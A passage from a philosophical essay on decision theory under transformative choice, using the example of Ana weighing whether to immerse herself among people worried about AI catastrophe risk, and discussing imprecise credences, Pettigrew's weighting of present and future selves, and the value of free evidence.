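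Alternatively, acting might narrow her credences. Refusing bet A could commit her to a credence of at least 0.6, after which she would want bet B. On this proposal, someone unsure whether it will rain should become confident that it will if she puts on a poncho, and confident that it won't if she puts on a suede jacket. Elga objects that she has learned nothing about the weather by choosing what to wear.

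Finally, she could plan to take bet B if she refuses bet A, or count the pair of refusals as irrational even though each is permissible. Elga replies by comparing her with someone who is offered only bet B. When they decide on bet B, both stand to win or lose the same amounts on the same claim, and both care only about money, so if one may refuse, the other may too. He thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

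### Replies to Elga

The argument fails against one of the rules in the table, Gamma-maximin. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts a correction on this point from Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A person who follows Gamma-maximin can work backwards from the second bet. If she has taken bet A, she will also take bet B, because B covers her possible loss and guarantees the $5. If she has refused bet A, she will refuse bet B, because B on its own might have a negative expected value. Her first choice is therefore between $5 and nothing, so she takes bet A. The rule has other drawbacks, including that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

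The same errata raise a further problem for the midpoint rule. Elga had assumed that people who follow it bet just as if they had exact credences, but Moss found a case in which someone following the rule bets in a way that nobody with exact credences would.

Levi's answer to the two bets is that a person who expects both offers should consider them together. She then has four plans.

| Plan | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
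|---|---|---|
| Take both | 5 | 5 |
| Take A only | −5 | 12.50 |
| Take B only | −7.50 | 10 |
| Take neither | 0 | 0 |

Taking neither is not E-admissible, since taking both is better on every credence. The other plans are all E-admissible, and a cautious person would take both bets. If she didn't expect the second offer, she couldn't have known she was giving up a sure gain, and Levi thinks she has nothing to reproach herself for.

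This is sensible advice, but it doesn't fully answer Elga. Someone who plans to take only bet B still has to take it when the time comes. By then she has already refused A, and E-admissibility applied to the remaining choice lets her refuse B too. She needs a reason to keep to her plan, and for most people "otherwise I'd have thrown away $5" is enough. But Elga's bettor can no longer get the guaranteed $5, and she cares only about what she can still win.

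Ana could face the same problem without anyone offering her a bet. Suppose an insurance policy for people who take up causes costs her 2 and gives her something worth 16 by her present values if she ends up convinced. The policy is worth 16*p* − 2, where *p* is her chance of conversion if she goes, and immersion is worth 2.5 − 16*p*. Each might be worth less than 0, but together they are worth 0.5 whatever *p* is. Ana may turn down both if she considers them separately, but even Gamma-maximin requires her to accept them if she considers them as a package. A real version might be an employer's promise to take her back on good terms, though few promises would cancel the disagreement so exactly.

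*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends imprecise credences more directly, arguing that a person who has them can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele think a rule may legitimately permit refusing both bets, provided it doesn't require it. They also object that Elga's reasoning would show that all goods can be ranked, because people who can't rank two goods against each other can get into similar trouble over a series of choices, and few philosophers would accept such a quick proof of that.

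Moss replies to Elga in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015) by comparing these choices with moral dilemmas. Suppose a woman is torn between taking a post with a relief agency abroad and staying to look after her sick father. She turns down the post, and a week later she turns down the flat near her father's house, so she does neither. If she changed her mind during the week, her behaviour is unfortunate but understandable. If she never changed her mind and just found each refusal acceptable at the time, she has been foolish. The comparison helps explain why people disagree about the bettor who refuses both bets, since they may be making different assumptions about whether she changed her mind.

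On Moss's account, a person with imprecise credences acts by identifying with one of them. She can refuse bet A by identifying with a high credence in rain, and should then take bet B unless she changes her mind. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, agrees with Moss that the answer to Elga comes from the philosophy of mind, not a special decision rule. Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means reasoning as if it were true for some purpose. This distinction could explain how someone can wear a poncho, as if rain were likely, without becoming any more confident that it will rain.

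However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Seamus Bradley that Moss's theory has trouble with a version of the Ellsberg choices. This is plausible because no single credence is consistent with the usual preferences about the urns, so a person who identifies with one credence at a time would have to keep changing her mind.

Elga shows that someone with imprecise credences has to keep track of how her choices fit together, which someone with an exact credence doesn't need to do. But he doesn't show that Ana's evidence supports an exact credence. If she picks 0.2 for convenience, she should also use it for connected decisions, such as whether to attend a weekend course first.

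### What Ana can do with "permitted"

Someone who asks whether to go, and is told she may go or stay, will probably feel that she hasn't had an answer. Jon Williamson argues that imprecise credences lead to paralysis. The encyclopedia responds that the theory is partly meant to represent options as incomparable. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help Ana decide how to reply to the invitation.

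The permissive rules still forbid some choices. The sect, for example, had a 0.6 chance of giving Ana a life she rates at −20. Even if her credence in that outcome ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, and every other outcome were worth +6, joining would be worth at most −4.4, or −3.2 with the discovery value of 3 for her new self. Declining is better at every credence in that range, so the permissive rules all forbid joining the sect, while they allow immersion. If a friend calls Ana reckless for going or timid for staying, she can reply that neither choice conflicts with her evidence.

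It also differs from a tie. If Ana were exactly indifferent, the smallest inducement would decide her choice. Suppose her employer offers to pay for the six months, which adds 0.5 to every ending. The range becomes −1.8 to 2.2, and she may still go or decline. The inducement would have to be worth more than 2.3 before the permissive rules required her to go. People who remain undecided after one of their options improves are often in this state, and they needn't be confused.

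*Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin, 2018) measures how much of the set supports each permitted option, to give a more informative answer. In Ana's case, going is best for credences from 0.05 to about 0.156, which is 42.5 per cent of the interval, and declining is best for the rest. These shares are useful to know, but she shouldn't choose declining just because its share is larger. Counting every credence in the interval equally in effect averages them to 0.175, an exact credence that she can't defend.

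Weirich observes in *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities* that thinking longer may not make a utility precise when a person lacks experience, or a probability precise when they lack information. Until Ana learns more, she needs another way to choose.

Levi's second stage gives Ana a way to break the deadlock. She may use security, but Levi also allows other secondary criteria, which express further things a person cares about, not hidden beliefs about what will happen. Neophobia could be one such criterion, as a preference for the life she knows. The wish to find out who she would become could be another, as long as she hasn't already counted it in her utilities. To use discovery as McQueen's tie-breaker, Ana had to know that she was evenly torn. Under Levi's rule, she needs to know only that both options are E-admissible, which she does.

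This is probably the best use for Paul's proposal in Ana's case. Out of curiosity, she can choose the six months among the worried but not the sect, because the sect doesn't reach the second stage. A more cautious person with the same credences and utilities can stay at home.

The calculations so far assume that the convinced life is worth −10. If Ana instead uses the +8 that she would give it as a convert, immersion is worth 2.5 + 2*p*, or between 2.6 and 3.1. Every rule in the table then selects immersion, including Gamma-maximin and the conservative rule.

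## Weighing the values of present and future selves

Suppose a perfectly reliable adviser tells Ana that she values the convinced life at −10 today and would value it at +8 once she was living it. She now knows her utilities but still doesn't know which number to use. She can't split her credence between the two, because each is correct at a different time. Expected utility theory requires one utility for each outcome and has no rule for a choice that changes the utilities.

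*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) gives examples that count against deciding by present values alone and against deciding by future values alone. Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension this month and get a free trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides now but probably won't then, so he will waste his money if he goes by his present values alone. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and a child she conceived now would very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. In three months the risk will be gone. If she conceives now, she will love the child too much to wish she had waited, so with her later values she would approve of either choice. Only her present values explain why she should obviously wait.

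Ana's beliefs would change too, but Pettigrew doesn't average those. People form credences to find the truth, and Ana's present credences can already reflect what she knows about her later ones. Values have no such shared aim, at least if no single set of values is correct. If Ana decided only by her present values, a later self could fairly complain that Ana had ignored its values.

### A weighted sum over selves

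Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of selves, one for each time in her life. The present self decides for all of them, like a chief executive who runs a company until a successor takes over. The decision procedure has four steps.

1. List the ways things might go. Each of these states includes what the chooser would value at each time in her life.
2. For each state, write down how much each self in it would value the way things turned out.
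3. Give each self a weight, with the weights in a state adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of their utilities.
4. Multiply each average by the chooser's present credence in that state, and add up the results.

In symbols, the value of an act *A* is

*V*(*A*) = Σₛ *P*(*s*) × Σᵢ *α*(*s*, *i*) × *u*(*s*, *i*)

where *P*(*s*) is her present credence in state *s* if she does *A*, *u*(*s*, *i*) is how much self *i* would value that state, and *α*(*s*, *i*) is that self's weight.

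Pettigrew illustrates this with Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values the police job at 3 and the conservation job at 5, because police work would leave her little room to direct herself. But people tend to take on values that suit their work, and there is evidence that police training causes such a change. As a police officer, Aneri would value the job at 10. If she gives her present self a weight of *α* and ignores her past, the police job is worth 3*α* + 10(1 − *α*). She should join the police if *α* is below 5/7, and otherwise choose conservation.

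### Ana's weight

Only one of Ana's endings changes her values. Let *w* now be the weight on her present values and 1 − *w* the weight on those she would have if convinced. The convinced life is then worth −10*w* + 8(1 − *w*), or 8 − 18*w*. With her original credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, immersion is worth

−0.5 + 1.8 + 0.2 × (8 − 18*w*) = 2.9 − 3.6*w*

Declining is still worth 0, because if she stays at home her values don't change.

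| Weight on present values | Convinced life | Immersion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −0.7 |
| 0.9 | −8.2 | −0.34 |
| 0.8 | −6.4 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | −1 | +1.1 |
| 0 | +8 | +2.9 |

She should go if *w* is below about 0.81. The weight can also settle the decision when her credences alone do not. If she weights the two sets of values equally, immersion is worth between 0.4 and 2.15 across her whole range of credences, so she should go even if her chance of conversion is as high as 0.3. If she counts only her present values, the worth of immersion ranges from −2.3 to 1.7, and the decision remains open.

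Ana should compare how convinced Ana would value the convinced life with how the Ana who stays at home would value staying. A friend who has already been through the immersion might tell her not to worry, because she'll be glad she went. The friend may well be right. Convinced Ana might value her new life at +8 and having stayed at home at −20. But the calculation leaves out the −20, and Pettigrew thinks it should. He imagines a cafeteria with two set menus. The first comes with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, but she is served the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes her hate both, chocolate slightly less, and she is served the chocolate. The first diner has the better meal, even though only the second prefers what she got to the alternative.

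Ana should check the +8 before using it, because it may reflect convinced Ana's beliefs as well as her values. Suppose convinced Ana would value her new life at +14 if the danger from AI is real and −4 if it isn't, and is two-thirds sure that it is real. Her expected value is then +8. But the procedure uses Ana's present credences. If she now thinks the danger is only one-third likely to be real, even assuming that she ends up convinced, the same values give +2. Immersion would then be worth 1.7 − 2.4*w*, and she should go only if *w* is below about 0.71.

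Pettigrew accepts that his method's answer can depend on how finely the chooser describes the outcomes. He recommends describing them in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's utility. This is sensible but demanding, since Ana would have to list everything the convinced Ana might care about, some of which may never have occurred to her. From here on, we assume that the +8 is already free of beliefs Ana doesn't share.

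### Two selves on one scale

The average also makes sense only if −10 and +8 are on the same scale. Averaging a person's utilities on two different scales is like averaging a Celsius reading with a Fahrenheit one. Her utilities represent her values equally well if she doubles them all or adds 5 to each. If convinced Ana's +8 for the convinced life is only +3 on present Ana's scale, the break-even weight falls from 0.81 to 0.73.

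The zero point of a utility scale matters as well as the size of its units. When a fixed committee compares two options, adding 5 to all of one member's utilities raises both options equally. But convinced Ana exists only if Ana goes, so adding 5 to her utilities raises the value of immersion but not of declining.

To match the scales, Pettigrew considers several methods that economists and philosophers have proposed for comparing different people. The economist John Harsanyi relied on empathy: someone who knows two friends well can ask whether she would rather be Ben in one situation or Camille in another. Ana would have to make this comparison with her convinced self, and Paul's main claim is that she can't. Another proposal sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew objects that a man with a morbid imagination could make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by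 thinking up worse tortures.

Looking for things that the person values equally before and after the change seems more promising. Aneri likes chocolate ice cream just as much after she becomes a police officer. But a complete outcome also includes her job, and she has changed her mind about that, so no complete outcome keeps its old value.

Pettigrew's own proposal is to match differences. A person may be able to judge that her liking for something has grown by as much as the gap she used to see between two other things. For example, convinced Ana might remember her old values and judge that the convinced life has gained three times the gap she once saw between ending concerned and staying at home. That gap was 6, so the gain is 18, which raises the value of the convinced life from −10 to +8. A second judgment like this about another outcome fixes both the unit and the zero.

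Ana needs these judgments before she goes, but convinced Ana would have to make them. She can ask converts, but they have to remember accurately what they used to care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Paul, in a 2022 review of Pettigrew's book, questioned whether such comparisons are meaningful. It adds that research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that the comparisons are difficult. Pettigrew mentions people who report much the same well-being some time after a calamity as before it, perhaps because they now measure their lives against something worse. A convert who rates her life at 8 out of 10 may have changed her scale in the same way.

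Still, anyone who gives future values any weight has to make a comparison of this kind. Erik makes a rough one when he decides that boredom at ninety counts for more than excitement now. Ana could treat +8 as a range, say from +3 to +15, and see whether her decision changes. The break-even weight then runs from 0.73 to 0.86, so if she gives her present values a weight outside that range, such as 0.6 or 0.95, the scale doesn't affect what she should do.

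### When the risk is part of the value

Pettigrew puts numbers on each self's values using the gamble method, which Randell criticises for leaving out the value of risk. To measure how much a climber values reaching the top of Everest, the method requires her to compare a gamble with reaching the top for sure, but she may not much value a climb that can't fail. In a transformative choice, the risk may be of becoming someone the chooser now disapproves of.

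In Ana's case, this applies best to the outcome in which she ends up concerned and her plans are intact. If she spent six months among persuasive people and kept her own judgment, she might be proud, but only because she could have lost it. If someone guaranteed that result in advance, she would have less to be proud of, so a utility of +6 for the guaranteed version may be too low.

Randell argues that it doesn't help to include the risk in the description and value "reaching the top after a dangerous climb". That outcome still guarantees that the climber survives, and it makes risk part of an outcome, whereas in the theory behind the method chances matter only for what they lead to. She doesn't think it helps to rely on people who have had the experience either. If their reports include the value of the risk, they didn't use the gamble method, so Pettigrew needs another method. A chooser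 who uses their numbers may also never think about the risks herself, and so be less prepared for them. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory accounts for people's attitudes to risk separately from their utilities, so it can't treat danger as part of what is good about a climb.

This is a problem for the theory of measurement, but less of one for the weighted sum. Ana isn't defending a theory of chance, so she can add something for having stayed calm. If that is worth 1 to her, immersion rises to 3.2 − 3.6*w* and the break-even weight to about 0.89. She has to judge the 1 directly, though, with no gamble to check it against. Randell also notes that some risks only make an experience worse, such as the dangers a parent accepts on a child's behalf. If other people depend on Ana's income, she may have to subtract something as well.

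### Other selves and other people

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul's other complaint in her 2022 review is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as third parties. His formula looks like the ones economists use to combine the preferences of a society. But Ana is choosing for herself, not for a group that includes her. She wants to know whether she could live that life as her own, and she can't find that out by averaging her values with someone else's.

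Pettigrew accepts the comparison. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), he places himself in a long tradition of doubt about the unified self, which includes some readings of Buddhist doctrine and David Hume. He argues that the present self has something like a moral duty to take account of later selves because its decisions affect them.

That argument works well for Erik, who will probably reach ninety whatever he decides, but less well for Ana, because if she declines, there will never be a convinced Ana for her to have wronged. People don't usually think they owe it to a merely possible person to create her because she would enjoy her life, and it is unclear why a merely possible self should have a stronger claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a related point by the philosopher Chan about Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should try to believe in God for the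 sake of eternal happiness. Chan argues that if faith would turn the unbeliever into someone else, the happiness wouldn't benefit the unbeliever. On this view, Ana may have no self-interested reason to count the +8.

Isaacs thinks Ana doesn't need to compromise between selves. As Randell reports his view, people can already care about what they will later want, and their present utilities can reflect this. That avoids Paul's complaint, because Ana's concern for her future would be one of her present concerns. But Pettigrew separates what a person values at a given time from the utilities she should use to decide, and in those terms Ana still has to settle how much she cares about satisfying values she doesn't yet hold.

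R. A. Briggs offers an alternative that draws on prudence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, Briggs gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in her life over those she would have had if things had gone differently, but no priority to present preferences over future ones. This explains why Erik should take into account the preferences he will have at ninety. For Ana the approach seems circular, since whether she ever has the convinced preferences depends partly on what she chooses. If she stays at home, they remain hypothetical and she was right to ignore them. If she goes and is convinced, they become actual preferences, just as her present ones are, and may support her having gone.

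### What could justify a weight

Pettigrew thinks rationality puts almost no limits on the weights beyond requiring them to add up to 1, but he gives reasons for choosing some over others. Equal weights, though they may look fair, reward people for adapting to their circumstances, whatever those are. Someone living under an oppressive regime might get a higher total by learning to love it than by helping to reform it, a result Pettigrew finds monstrous.

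The sect example shows the same fault. Suppose its members come to value their lives at +30, while Ana now values such a life at −20, and that she loses nothing if the sect fails to convert her. With a 0.6 chance of conversion, joining is worth 18 − 30*w*. If she gives both sets of values equal weight, joining is worth 3 and immersion 1.1, so the method again favors the group that is best at making its recruits ecstatic. With *w* at 0.7, joining is worth −3 and immersion 0.38.

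Pettigrew therefore suggests giving more weight to selves who are closer to the present one. He takes the idea from Derek Parfit, who thought that shared memories, beliefs and values often matter more in ethics than being the same person. In Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist arranges to give away the land he will inherit and makes his wife promise not to let him cancel the gift. Years later he has lost his ideals and asks her to let him cancel it. Parfit thought she should refuse, because the older man can't release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

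If closeness sets the weights, a future self's values count for less the further they move from Ana's, so she doesn't gain influence just by becoming more fervent. But the small weights of many future selves can add up. Suppose convinced Ana would live for forty years, with one self for each year. To keep *w* above 0.81, this year's Ana would need more than 165 times the weight of each later one. Her past selves could add weight to her present values, which they shared. Pettigrew argues that a person may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for her, and Ana's younger self, who worked hard for the career she might now give up, is a good candidate.

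In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that weighting values by their closeness to the present self ignores whether they are morally better. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that by the time he retires he would rather spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. If closer values get more weight, he should sign. Fernanda wants the portraits now but will later want to give to charity, so by the same reasoning she should order the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give Fernanda's later values more weight because they are morally better. The formula allows this, but it also allows almost any other weighting, so Burri concludes that it is more useful for checking a decision than for reaching one. She doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

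Ana doesn't know whether she is more like Fernando or Fernanda. If immersion would make her care more about strangers and future generations, she might regard that as an improvement and set *w* well below 0.81. If it would mainly make her care about her new friends' approval, she has good reason to keep *w* near 1 and stay at home. Values she adopted because she understood something deserve more weight than values she picked up from the people around her.

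## Reading arguments as a way of gathering evidence

Reading the arguments may help Ana find out whether AI poses a high risk of catastrophe, which is either true or false, unlike the taste of durian. So far, her calculations have treated becoming convinced only as something that might happen to her. But if the danger is real, she would want to know about it even by her present values.

### Why free evidence should help

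In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer probabilities that rest on more evidence. Suppose a gambler is considering a bet on a horse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey is riding it, and another given everything the gambler knows. On the theory Ayer was criticising, each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so it is unclear why the gambler should rely on the second when deciding whether to bet.

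The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a three-page note in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points out that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a similar argument in 1931. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same result in a note found in his archive in 1986. Good's theorem concerns someone who can look at evidence before she chooses, without losing anything by looking. Looking first never has lower expected utility than choosing straight away, and it has higher expected utility if she might see something that would make another option better than her original choice.

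Suppose Ana's credence that the risk is high is 0.2, and she is wondering whether to change career to work on it. These utilities are made up for this example and reflect her present values.

| | Risk is high | Risk is low |
|---|---|---|
| Change career | +4 | −4 |
| Keep career | −6 | 0 |

If she changes careers and the risk is low, she gives up her old career for nothing. If she stays and the risk is high, she ignores a danger she could have helped with. Without reading anything, she stays, because changing has an expected value of 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 4, or −2.4, and staying has an expected value of 0.2 × (−6), or −1.2. Changing is better only if her credence that the risk is high exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

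Now suppose she can read the arguments first. She would find them convincing with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.3 if it is low. There is therefore a 0.16 chance that the risk is high and she finds them convincing, and a 0.24 chance that the risk is low and she still finds them convincing. If she does find them convincing, her credence that the risk is high should rise to 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.24) = 0.4, and she should change career. If she doesn't, it should fall to about 0.07, and she should stay.

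The next table splits each option's expected utility according to how she reacts.

| | She finds them convincing | She doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change career | −0.32 | −2.08 | −2.40 |
| Keep career | −0.96 | −0.24 | −1.20 |
| Choose after reading | −0.32 | −0.24 | −0.56 |

Reading first raises her expected utility from −1.2 to −0.56, a gain of 0.64.

The table also contains the idea of the proof. If Ana chooses without reading, she has to pick one row and accept both of its entries. If she reads first, she can take the better entry in each column. Whichever row she would have picked, the better entry in a column is at least as high as that row's entry, so the sum of the better entries is at least as high as the row's total. In symbols, write *f*(*j*, *k*) for what option *j* contributes when she sees result *k*. Then

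Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

where *f*(*j*, *k*) is the sum, over the hypotheses *H*, of *P*(*H*) × *P*(*k* given *H*) × the utility of *j* if *H* is true.

Reading the arguments benefits Ana only on average. If she reads them, there is a 24 per cent chance that she will change career and end up 4 worse off than if she had not read them, and a 16 per cent chance that she will end up 10 better off. Reading is worthwhile because the expected gain (0.16 × 10 = 1.6) is larger than the expected loss (0.24 × 4 = 0.96).

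### What the theorem assumes

The theorem holds only under these conditions.

- Looking at the evidence costs nothing, and the same options remain open afterwards.
- The chooser can list the things she might learn, and exactly one of them will turn out to be true.
- Neither looking nor acting affects which hypothesis is true.
- Her utilities stay the same.
- She is certain that she will conditionalise, which means adopting the credences she previously had on the supposition that she would learn what she has now learned.
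- She has exact credences and maximises expected utility, both before and after.

Arguments fit these conditions less well than weather reports do. The standard theory assumes that a person's credences already reflect every logical consequence of what she believes, so a perfectly logical Ana would learn nothing from an argument whose premises she already accepted. The real Ana hasn't worked out all the consequences. The example avoids this problem by treating her reaction to the arguments as what she observes, so it matters how reliable her reactions are.

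### Finding an argument convincing

Suppose the arguments are so skilfully written that they would persuade Ana with probability 0.8 whether the risk is high or low. Her reaction is then no evidence at all. If she knows this and can act on it, her credence stays at 0.2, she keeps her career and reading has done her no harm. But if she changes career whenever she finds the arguments convincing, reading is worth

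0.8 × (−2.4) + 0.2 × (−1.2) = −2.16

which is 0.96 worse than not reading.

For cases between these two, let *f* be the chance that the arguments would persuade her if the risk were low. Reading them and acting on her reaction is then worth 0.4 − 3.2*f*, which is better than −1.2 only if *f* is below 0.5. So Ana needs to know how easily the arguments would persuade her if their conclusion were false. She can't learn this from measured changes in other readers' opinions alone, because the risk is either high for all of those readers or low for all of them. If it is high, we would expect the arguments to persuade 80 per cent of them in both of her examples.

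A perfect reasoner would allow for *f* automatically. But someone who has just read a convincing argument usually thinks that its conclusion is probably true, and doesn't treat her conviction as one more piece of data of doubtful quality.

In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that this kind of self-doubt can make it rational to refuse free evidence. In one example, Ann may bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. Before the first toss, neither bet is worth more than $0 to her. If she watches that toss and it lands heads, she should become two-thirds confident of heads on the second and make the small bet, which is now worth a third of a dollar. But she fears she would read too much into one toss and make the large bet, which at those odds is worth −$2. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is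 more than one in seven, she does better not to watch.

This can be the right decision even if Ann would never overreact, since it depends only on her present doubt. Neth thinks such doubt is reasonable because whether a person will conditionalise tomorrow is an empirical question. She could, for example, have a stroke tonight. He explains blind marking in the same way. A teacher who sees that a paper is by George, who got an A last time, may give that fact more weight than it deserves.

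This could easily become an excuse for a closed mind, since anyone who dislikes a conclusion can say that they would only be talked into it. It is a good reason only if the chooser expects to reason worse after looking than she does now. The difficulty of the subject alone gives Ana no reason to protect her credence of 0.2, because she formed it with the same fallible mind. Living for six months among people whose approval she wants does give her a reason, though reading a book alone for an afternoon probably doesn't.

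Ana could also ask a sceptical friend to judge the argument. Suppose the friend would find it convincing with probability 0.9 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. Even if Ana's own reaction is uninformative, changing career only when both of them are convinced is worth about −0.78, which is better than not reading. Leaving the judgment entirely to the friend would be slightly better, at −0.68, because Ana's reaction only adds noise.

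### One-sided arguments

The people Ana would spend her six months with would also choose what she reads. Neth describes a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on which horse will win. A gambler who listens learns what the stranger is willing to tell her, not which horse is likely to win, since the stranger may be clueless or lying.

One-sided selection can mislead Ana even if every argument she hears is honest. Suppose that an argument she comes across by chance has a 60 per cent probability of favouring concern if the risk is high, and 40 per cent if it is low. If she came across five independent arguments in a row that favoured concern, her credence that the risk is high should rise from 0.2 to about 0.65. But worried people could find five such arguments whether the risk is high or low. If Ana knows that they picked the five, the number of arguments alone should not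 change her credence from 0.2.

Strictly speaking, Good's theorem still holds here. Her evidence includes the fact that a worried group chose the arguments, and if she takes that into account, hearing them can't lower her expected utility. But after several months she may forget to do so, and she may also have heard the same argument from ten people and counted it ten times. Neth thinks a person can reasonably refuse to talk to a manipulator who says only true things, because she may not trust herself to discount them properly.

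Ana can still learn from selected arguments if she pays attention to how good they are. She should become less worried if a committed group's best case has an obvious flaw, and more worried if it is stronger than she would expect from people defending a mistake. She can judge this better if she has also read the best replies.

### Costs and changed values

Reading the arguments raised Ana's expected utility by 0.64, so she should read them only if the time and effort lower it by less than that. In her earlier table, spending six months and remaining unconvinced lowered her utility by 1. If the two scales match, immersion isn't worthwhile unless it is much more informative than the reading in this example, while a weekend with a couple of books may well be worth it. If she could find out for certain whether the risk is high, her expected utility would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.8, which is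 2 more than it is now. No study of the arguments can therefore be worth more than 2 to this decision, though it may have other benefits.

Knowing something can itself make a person worse off. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives the example of someone deciding whether to read *Murder on the Orient Express* or go for a walk when a friend offers to reveal the murderer. The information is free in the ordinary sense but not in Good's, because it makes the novel less enjoyable. For Ana, the equivalent harm is dread. If finding the arguments convincing would make her life worse by some amount whatever she did next, she has a 0.4 chance of suffering that loss, and reading is no longer worthwhile once the loss exceeds 1.6.

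Good's theorem also requires the chooser's utilities to stay the same, which is why Neth sets transformative experiences aside. Suppose Ana updates her credences perfectly, but the people she spends time with while reading make the new career more attractive to her, adding 5 to its utility whether the risk is high or low. She would then change career even if she found every argument weak. Reading would be worth −2.4 by her present values, compared with −1.2 for not reading, but +2.6 by her later values. If she gives her present values a weight of *w*, reading is worth 2.6 − 5*w*, so she should read only if *w* is below 0.76. Whether learning what she did was good for her depends again on how she weighs her two sets of values, even though nothing she learned was false or misleading.

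Ana therefore has a reason to study the arguments apart from the immersion where she can. Reading a book at home can change her credences in much the same way, without surrounding her with people who may also change what she wants.

### Readers who dislike risk

*Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010), by Lara Buchak, argues that looking for more evidence can be irrational when the gains don't make up for the risk that it will mislead. In her risk-weighted theory, a cautious person values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by a discounted chance of getting it. One simple way to discount the chance is to square it.

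Suppose the arguments would persuade Ana with probability 0.8 if the risk is high and 0.4 if it is low. If she maximises expected utility, reading them is still worthwhile, because its expected utility is −0.88, compared with −1.2 for not reading. The calculation is different if Ana is cautious and squares her probabilities.

- Keeping her career without reading: the worst outcome is −6, with a 0.8 chance of doing 6 better. This is worth −6 + 0.8² × 6, or −2.16.
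- Reading, then changing career if persuaded: the worst outcome is again −6. She has a 0.96 chance of getting at least −4, a 0.64 chance of at least 0, and a 0.16 chance of +4. This is worth −6 + 0.96² × 2 + 0.64² × 4 + 0.16² × 4, or about −2.42.

So she would rather not read. (The −2.16 matches the earlier figure for acting on worthless persuasion only by coincidence.) Once persuaded, though, she would change career, because changing would then be worth about −3.11 to her and staying about −3.33. Before reading, she minds the 32 per cent chance of needlessly giving up her career more than she values the chance of learning about a real danger.

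Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if this sort of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even when all that matters is having accurate beliefs. Others take the same result as a reason to reject the theory. Neth reports that R. A. Briggs and Arif Ahmed object to the theory on these grounds, and that Buchak herself considers the result a serious drawback.

Ana doesn't have to settle that dispute if the arguments are good enough evidence. With the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3, the cautious Ana also reads, because reading gives her about −1.98 and not reading gives her −2.16. With this much caution, she would decline to read only if the arguments were fairly poor at separating a real danger from an imaginary one.

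### When evidence makes credences less exact

Evidence can also widen a person's set of credences, which philosophers call dilation. Bradley and Steele imagine ten black and ten white marbles in two urns of ten, with no information about how they are distributed. Someone tosses a coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 or loses 1. Before the bettor learns which urn it is, she knows that the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet is worth 1. Once she learns that it is, say, the first urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might hold anything from no black marbles to ten. The bet is now worth between −1 and 3.

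A bettor who follows Gamma-maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the highest minimum expected value, would take the bet if she didn't know the urn and refuse it if she did. She can foresee this, so she would pay anything up to 1 to avoid finding out. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld had earlier found similar cases. They suggested that Bayesian theory with a single prior, which starts from exact credences, was the only theory of rational choice they knew of that never requires or permits paying to avoid free evidence.

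The same thing can happen to Ana if she isn't sure how reliable her reactions are. Suppose every member of her imaginary committee puts the chance of high risk at 0.2, but their estimates of *f*, the chance that the arguments would persuade her if the risk were low, range from 0.2 to 0.8. If she then finds the arguments convincing, her credence in high risk changes from exactly 0.2 to a range of 0.2 to 0.5. Under Gamma-maximin she would then change career, since the lowest expected value of changing is −2.4 and that of staying is −3. But before she reads, the plan of reading and changing career if persuaded has a lowest expected value of −2.16, against −1.2 for not reading. She should therefore refuse to read, and even give up as much as 0.96 in expected value to avoid it.

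This looks paradoxical, because Good's theorem applies to each committee member separately. No member thinks reading would do harm if he could decide alone what to do afterwards. But the committee decides together, and the member who thinks her reaction is worthless can foresee that the others may act on it. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who has himself tied to the mast because he can't control what he will do when he hears the sirens.

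Bradley and Steele prove that maximality, the rule that excludes an option only if a single alternative is better on every credence, always permits someone to look at free evidence, though it may also permit her to avoid it or even pay to avoid it. They think no plausible rule for imprecise credences does better, so they give up the principle that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational and keep the weaker principle that doing so should never be compulsory.

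This settlement is reasonable and suits Ana. Imprecision alone doesn't oblige her to stay ignorant unless she follows a rule as pessimistic as Gamma-maximin. She can narrow the range for *f* before she starts if she learns more about her own reliability, for example by recalling how often arguments that convinced her later proved flawed.

### Possibilities Ana can't yet formulate

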